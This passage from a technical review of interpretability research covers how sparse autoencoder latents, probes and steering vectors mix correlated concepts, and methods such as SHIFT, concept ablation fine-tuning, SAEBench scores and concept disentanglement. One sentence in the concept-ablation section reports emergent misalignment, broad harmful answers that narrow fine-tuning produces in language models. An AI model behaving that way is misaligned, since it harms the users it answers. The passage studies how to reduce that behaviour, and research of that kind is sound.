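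The disagreement may come partly from where the researchers measured activations. Kozlowski and colleagues measured at the last position before the model answers, where the persona's effect is strongest. The effect was about half as large when they averaged over the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues measured at the answer itself. Sturgeon and colleagues measured at the end of a statement in the user's message, where the activations are less likely to reflect an upcoming reply. But they got similar results when they put the statement in the model's own turn, so position can't fully explain the disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues also used settled facts, while a partisan prompt concerns disputed ones, and a short prompt may have less effect than a long conversation.

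The same latent can also do different things in different contexts outside role-play. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next word changed. Few latents had a consistent effect in one direction, and even some with clear labels did not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical latent that links gender with profession. A developer might use it to reduce bias, then find that it does something else in contexts where the two are unrelated.

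### Noticing the failure in advance

A warning before an explanation fails would be useful, preferably one that needs no labels. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting active latents. An autoencoder learns to represent familiar activations with few latents, so it may need more for unfamiliar ones.

Researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typos, then trained an autoencoder on its activations. When they put one typo into every word, the text activated nearly 30% more latents than the clean version. The number of active latents rose steadily with the share of words containing typos. Each character was a separate token, so the typos did not make the input longer.

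The number of active latents also rose in Llama 3.1 8B as typos increased, and so did the model's mistakes. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But typos can split a word into more tokens here, and longer inputs may activate more latents for that reason alone. The result also doesn't show that the count can be used to predict which answers will be wrong.

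Suresh and colleagues combine the count with the reconstruction error in an energy score:

$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-Dz\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations $x$ from the latents' activations $z$ and their directions $D$, divided by the usual error $s$. In the second, $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ is active, so a rarely used latent adds more to the score. The small model's average score rose from 528 on clean text to 569 when half the words had typos. When only a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so the score is better at detecting a change in a whole batch than in a single input.

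The score did help identify useful training examples. When Suresh and colleagues trained the small model further on text with typos, training on examples with high scores reduced its final error by over 3% more than training on those with the lowest scores.

Suresh and colleagues tested only autoencoders with a penalty on total activation. Autoencoders with a hard limit on the number of active latents, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), activate the same number for every input, so only the reconstruction error or the choice of latents can signal unfamiliar data.

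A broken correlation is also harder to detect than a typo, because each part of the input can be familiar. Suppose a dictionary for the thousand photographs separates the features properly, with one latent each for cow, camel, grass and sand. Each latent is active on half the photographs, so $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ is zero, and a cow on sand gets the same energy score as a cow on grass. The score therefore doesn't reveal the broken correlation. If the dictionary instead has a latent for each combination, the one for "cow on sand" is active on only 2.5% of photographs and adds 3.7 to the score at an activation of 1, compared with 0.1 for "cow on grass".

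The score also may not rise when labels fail the way Karne's did, because an inactive latent adds nothing to it. Karne suggests flagging latents that respond differently to equivalent inputs, such as a text and its translation, but hasn't tested this as a safeguard.

A reversed direction may be the hardest failure to notice. The opposite-day prompt and the chakras conversation are in ordinary, correctly spelt English, so there is no obvious reason for the number of active latents to rise, though nobody seems to have checked. Testing the probe during a conversation on a few questions with known answers would not be enough. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the probe would have passed a test on general questions while reversing its scores for answers about the conversation's topic.

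## Interventions that separate or remove a correlated feature

A probe, a latent or a concept vector can track a concept on every available example even if the network never uses that concept, or stores it only in combination with something else. Changing the activations is a stronger test. If a network stores an animal separately from the ground it stands on, a researcher should be able to remove the information about the ground from the activations and leave the information about the animal intact.

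Two of the small networks trained on cows and camels represent the animal's shape *s* and the ground *g* differently. The first keeps them as separate numbers and classifies photographs using 0.2*s* + 0.8*g*. The second keeps only the sum *s* + *g*. Both classify at least 95% of the training photographs correctly. Setting *g* to zero in the first network leaves 0.2*s*, which classifies every photograph correctly, including those of cows on sand. The second network has no separate *g* to set to zero, and removing the sum also removes the shape information.

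A failed removal is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may have merged the two features, or the researcher may have removed the wrong direction from a network that represents them separately.

### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a removal procedure called SHIFT. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They fitted a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then applied SHIFT in four steps.

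They began by estimating how much each sparse autoencoder latent contributed to the classifier's answers. If $m$ measures the classifier's error on a biography $x$, the effect of latent $i$ is the change in $m$ when its activation $z_i$ becomes zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i=m(x\mid z_i=0)-m(x)$$

Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every latent, so they approximated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive $m$ is to small changes in each activation. This gave 67 influential latents. They read examples of general text that activated each one and judged whether the latent was relevant to the task. They rejected 55, including latents that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies, and set them to zero. An optional last step trains the classifier further on the same biographies, with those latents still set to zero.

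The table shows accuracy in percent on biographies split equally among male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the share of answers that matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
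| 55 latents removed using gender labels on balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels on balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Unlike last-layer retraining, SHIFT doesn't need examples that break the correlation. The labels were consistent with using either gender or profession, so a person had to determine which one the classifier should use, and did so by interpreting the latents. Neurons were too hard to interpret for this. Even when Marks and colleagues used balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the results were much worse than removing latents.

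The result is impressive, but it was easier to achieve because the people judging the latents had built the dataset and knew that gender was the unwanted cue. A hospital would have a harder time if it did not suspect that the scanner was an unwanted cue. The judges also had to remove 55 of the 67 latents, so gender was evidently spread across many of them.

### Removing concepts during training

After further training on the biased biographies, the classifier's answers matched gender slightly less often, and its worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points. The training could have restored the classifier's reliance on gender, which still predicted every label. But with the gender latents gone, using profession was apparently the easiest way to reduce the remaining error.

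Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, applied the same idea to the fine-tuning of language models. They identify directions for unwanted concepts and remove them from the activations while the model trains. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, this replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

so that training cannot reduce the error by relying on $v$. They tried this on three tasks. One was emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that narrow fine-tuning can produce. Removing the chosen directions cut the misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the fine-tuning task, and they did not change the training data.

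The method depends on which directions are chosen. If $v$ also encodes something the task needs, the model cannot use that information during training either. The model can still learn to use the unwanted concept if it is also encoded along directions that nobody identified.

### A score for removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. It starts with a probe fitted on biased data, sets to zero a fixed number of latents associated with the unwanted concept, and tests the same probe on balanced data. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

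$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after ablation}}-A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline is the biased probe's accuracy, and the oracle is a probe fitted on balanced data. Suppose, for example, that the biased probe has 60% accuracy and the oracle 90%. If removing 20 latents raises the biased probe's accuracy to 72%, the score is 12/30 = 0.4. If the removal also damages the probe's information about profession and accuracy instead falls to 54%, the score is −0.2. By the same formula, SHIFT's actual result before further training would be 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86, although a person chose its latents from several parts of the network.

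Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero because steering is a weaker test of separation. Increasing a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that encodes it.

Two other tests measure side effects. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for the other classes still work. RAVEL swaps latent values between two cities. A successful swap makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

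Across more than 200 autoencoders, the nested Matryoshka design did best at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B. Most other designs got worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, because wider dictionaries tend to break concepts into narrower pieces. The decline persisted when they varied the number of latents removed, which counts against the simpler explanation that removing a fixed number changes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka design did not have this advantage.

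### A perfect dictionary with a mediocre score

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit of the benchmark by one of its authors, recommends that researchers stop using the spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation metrics.

Current removal scores are low. A widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents, scored 0.174 with 10 latents removed and 0.351 with 500 removed. Chanin ran the test five times on this autoencoder with different random seeds. Based on the spread of those scores, a difference between two single runs means little unless it exceeds about 0.031 with 10 removals or 0.086 with 500.

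More worryingly, the score with 500 removals fell as the autoencoders trained. With 10 removals, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. By this measure, a barely trained autoencoder would rank above a fully trained one.

Chanin then used the 16,384 synthetic features of *SynthSAEBench*, where each dictionary's true quality can be measured. The table gives the rank correlation between the removal score and how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones, across 35 trained autoencoders.

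| Latents removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Even with only 10 latents removed, 11 of the 35 scored higher than a dictionary that Chanin built directly from the true features. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary stores the spurious feature in a single latent, but the benchmark also removes nine others, some of which the probe may need. Removing 500 would do much more damage.

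The synthetic results are somewhat fragile, since the correlation with 10 removals ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the data. But the falling scores came from a real language model, and together the two findings are strong evidence against ranking autoencoders this way. They do not undermine SHIFT's result, which is based on accuracy measured directly in each group.

Researchers have kept using the score. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) introduced a way of training autoencoders that requires the direction that detects a latent and the direction that rebuilds the activations from it to have a dot product of 1. This improved removal scores at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the new method scored better than standard training when more than about 110 latents were active at once, and marginally worse otherwise. That marginal difference may be due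 to the noise Chanin measured.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, treat the score only as supporting evidence. They trained language models on their own output for five generations and adapted an existing autoencoder to each generation. These autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as those adapted to models trained on real text. But in Pythia-160M, the information needed for various tasks was less concentrated in the top few latents, although probes on all the latents could still find it. A removal procedure that works on one version of a model may therefore need to target more latents in the next.

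### Hiding words while the autoencoder trains

If co-occurrence in the training text gives a sparse autoencoder bad latents, breaking up the co-occurrence might help. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, April 2026) proposes replacing each token with "..." with 30% probability while collecting activations to train the autoencoder. The language model itself does not change.

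Suppose "cow" and "grass" are single tokens in one sentence. Both survive 49% of the time, and exactly one survives 42% of the time. The autoencoder therefore gets many examples of cows without grass, even if the original text had none.

On Pythia-160M, a score for avoiding feature absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 when 20 latents were active at once. On Gemma-2-2B it rose from 90.8 to 94.6, but with 80 active latents it fell from 99.0 to 97.3. The gains are slightly puzzling because the benchmark tests absorption using the first letters of words. "Short" and its first letter belong to the same token, so masking hides both or neither. The method may help by changing the context around unmasked words, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest, rather than by separating those two features directly.

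They also report removal scores, shown here in percent.

| Active latents | Pythia, ordinary | Pythia, masked | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| 40 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 32.8 |

Half of the differences are under two points and are probably noise, judging by Chanin's repeated runs. The other half are gains of 4 to 12 points, which look more substantial, but Chanin also found that retraining the same designs from different seeds could change which one scored best.

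Probing on unfamiliar data is a better test of the method's purpose. Across eight datasets whose inputs differed from the training data, masking improved the average AUROC of probes on the latents by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, but ordinary probes on the activations still did better.

### Beards, neckties and right angles

Concept vectors can also mix correlated attributes. In CelebA, beards and neckties both occur mostly on men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari et al., 2025) found that concept vectors computed separately for such attributes point in similar directions. Adding the "necktie" vector to a photograph's representation in an image generator produced a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses.

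Their remedy computes all the vectors at once and penalises any that are not at right angles. If $C$ is a matrix with one concept vector of length 1 in each row, $CC^\top$ lists the cosine between every pair. The method minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{fit}}+\alpha\,\|CC^\top-I\|_F^2$$

The first term keeps each vector pointing from examples without the concept towards examples with it. The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, that is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. For two vectors with cosine similarity $c$, the penalty is $2c^2$.

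In the cow photographs, subtracting averages gave a "cow" vector with a shape component of 2 and a ground component of 1.8. The same method gives a "grass" vector with a shape component of 1.8 and a ground component of 2. Their cosine is 0.994, so the penalty is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. Rotating the two vectors apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular makes the "cow" vector pure shape and the "grass" vector pure ground, which is correct if the network stores the two separately.

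Erogullari and colleagues made the vectors for the 40 CelebA attributes almost perfectly perpendicular with little loss in average AUROC. Moderate values of $\alpha$ raised the average slightly, while very large values made it fall sharply. AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A drop could mean that the new vector lost part of the concept, or that it no longer includes a correlated attribute that still helped on the test photographs.

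They also planted a shortcut by stamping a time onto 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. A network trained on these photographs did badly when every test photograph had a timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary "timestamp" vector from its activations improved accuracy on those photographs a little but reduced it considerably on clean ones. Subtracting the perpendicular vector instead gave good accuracy on both timestamped and clean photographs. This is their most convincing result because it measures the intervention's effect on the network's answers.

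### When the right angle is wrong

A timestamp and a white box are unrelated, so a network gains little by representing them together. Other concepts may overlap. Beards and moustaches, for example, are both facial hair, so a network could use some of the same activations for both. Making their vectors perpendicular would then misrepresent how the network encodes them.

Suppose a network represents "cow" and "grass" as directions 60 degrees apart, and a researcher has measured both correctly on balanced photographs. Turning each outwards by 15 degrees makes them perpendicular. The new "cow" direction then equals 1.12 times the network's cow direction minus 0.30 times its grass direction, so adding it to the network's activations would add the cow feature and remove some of the grass feature.

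The penalty uses only the angle, so it can't distinguish this case from the one where the overlap came from a lopsided set of photographs. It also doesn't help when the network has merged the two features completely, because it would push one of the vectors towards activations that represent neither. Lim and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to realign a dictionary with new data, since closing the geometric gap alone made the explanations worse.

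### Estimating every concept together

An alternative is to control for the other concepts and let the angles come out as they may. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, do this by regressing the activations on all the concept labels at once. With the activations $Z$ and labels $Y$ for $n$ examples, both shifted to have averages of zero, the vectors are the rows of

$$B=\Bigl(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n}+\alpha I\Bigr)^{-1}\frac{Y^\top Z}{n}$$

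The matrix $Y^\top Y/n$ records how often the labels occur together, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for this overlap. The small penalty $\alpha$ keeps the result stable when two labels are nearly identical.

With a negligible penalty, the regression on the thousand photographs gives a "cow" vector of (2, 0) and a "grass" vector of (0, 2), where the two components are shape and ground. If the network stored the features 60 degrees apart, the vectors would also be 60 degrees apart. The method relies on the 50 exceptions because, if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the two labels would be identical and the regression would give both concepts the same mixed vector.

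Zhou and Gerych used photographs of objects labeled for 256 concepts and took their representations from a frozen image-and-text network followed by a small trainable network called an adapter. With ordinary training of the adapter, the typical overlap between concept vectors was 0.171 when the vectors were computed as averages and 0.111 when they were estimated jointly. Random directions in a space of this size would have an overlap of 0.0625. Lopsided data therefore accounted for much of the overlap, but not all.

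They then trained adapters to push the concept vectors apart. To test the result, they added up the vectors for ten attributes of a picture and searched for that picture among pictures of 278 kinds of object absent from training. The table shows how often the search ranked the picture in the top five. Every row uses joint estimates for the final test.

| Vectors pushed apart during training | Overlap | Picture found |
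|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| None, but made perpendicular afterwards | 0 | 65.7% |
| Averages | 0.109 | 51.8% |
| Joint estimates | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Making the vectors perpendicular afterwards gave only about half the gain of training the representation to separate the joint estimates. This supports the objection to imposing right angles, which removed the overlap between the vectors but left the underlying representation unchanged. Separating the averages did worse than no separation at all, presumably because those vectors already mixed concepts.

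ConceptBasis avoids the objection by changing the representation until separate vectors describe it better, so its vectors provide little evidence about how the original network stored concepts. They were also worse at detecting single concepts, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.907 for averages from the ordinary adapter, which can benefit from features that usually accompany a concept. The regression corrects only for concepts on its list, using labels supplied by a language model.

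Rane and colleagues make the broader criticism that forcing concept vectors to be perpendicular treats one symptom of asking about each concept in isolation. They tested ICON, which considers all the concepts together, in a simulation where they knew how much each concept mattered. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones increased 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed. ICON's overall error at the last hidden layer was still sizeable at 0.22 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

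### Can a correlation predict what an intervention will do?

Researchers often choose latents by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour, then steer or remove them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally can't determine the effect of the intervention, or even its sign.

Ordinary inputs show how a network responds only to the combinations of activations they produce, while an intervention can create new combinations. In a simple example, two activations are always equal on ordinary inputs, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, and its slope implies that raising the first by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising the first alone leaves the output unchanged.

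Anyone with access to the network can compute the gradient as well. If $\Delta(H)$ is the planned change to the activations $H$, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the sensitivity of the output $F$ to each of them, the average effect of a small intervention is

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb E\bigl[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

In the simple example, the planned change is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so the predicted effect is correctly zero.

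Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on four language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The table shows the median size of the gradient-based effect relative to the probe's prediction for steering. It also shows how often each method correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the right answer's score.

| Model | Effect relative to probe's prediction | Direction right, gradient | Direction right, probe |
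|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's results are below 50% partly because of the scoring. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for the many latents that were active only on earlier tokens, and these predictions counted as wrong. Probes that average over the whole prompt avoid most of this problem, but they still overestimate the effects.

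Guo and colleagues found that sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight, in every combination of model and task. They picked one case afterwards as an illustration. On a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

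SHIFT already chose its latents by estimated effect, which may be part of why it worked. Gradients predict the effects of small interventions well and remained useful when the change was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, but at five times that size their predictions were off by more than half for most latents. Mueller and colleagues used five times the maximum activation when they found that steering latents for one concept also affected several others.

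The gradient predicts the change in only one chosen output, so a latent that strongly raises "Turkish" might also change many other outputs. To separate two correlated concepts, a researcher would have to compute each latent's effect on both and look for latents that affect only one.

### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

A common steering method that doesn't require an autoencoder runs a model on pairs of texts, one showing a behaviour and one not, and averages the differences between their activations. Adding the resulting steering vector to the model's activations later should encourage the behaviour, but on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite effect.

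*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why steering is unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same average, and therefore the same steering vector, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes neither example well.

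Steering also worked better when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The measurements fit that explanation, but they are correlations across datasets in one model. Examples that differ in many irrelevant ways could also produce scattered differences.

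Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt, which produced vectors pointing in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour. The vectors from each type worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so whether a vector works apparently depends more on the behaviour than on the wording used to elicit it.

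Both of Braun's measures help predict whether steering will work as intended, but neither can detect a correlation present in every training pair. If every pair compares a cow on grass with a camel on sand, every difference is (2, 2) in shape and ground. The differences agree perfectly and the examples are perfectly separated, but steering towards "cow" adds as much grass as cow shape.
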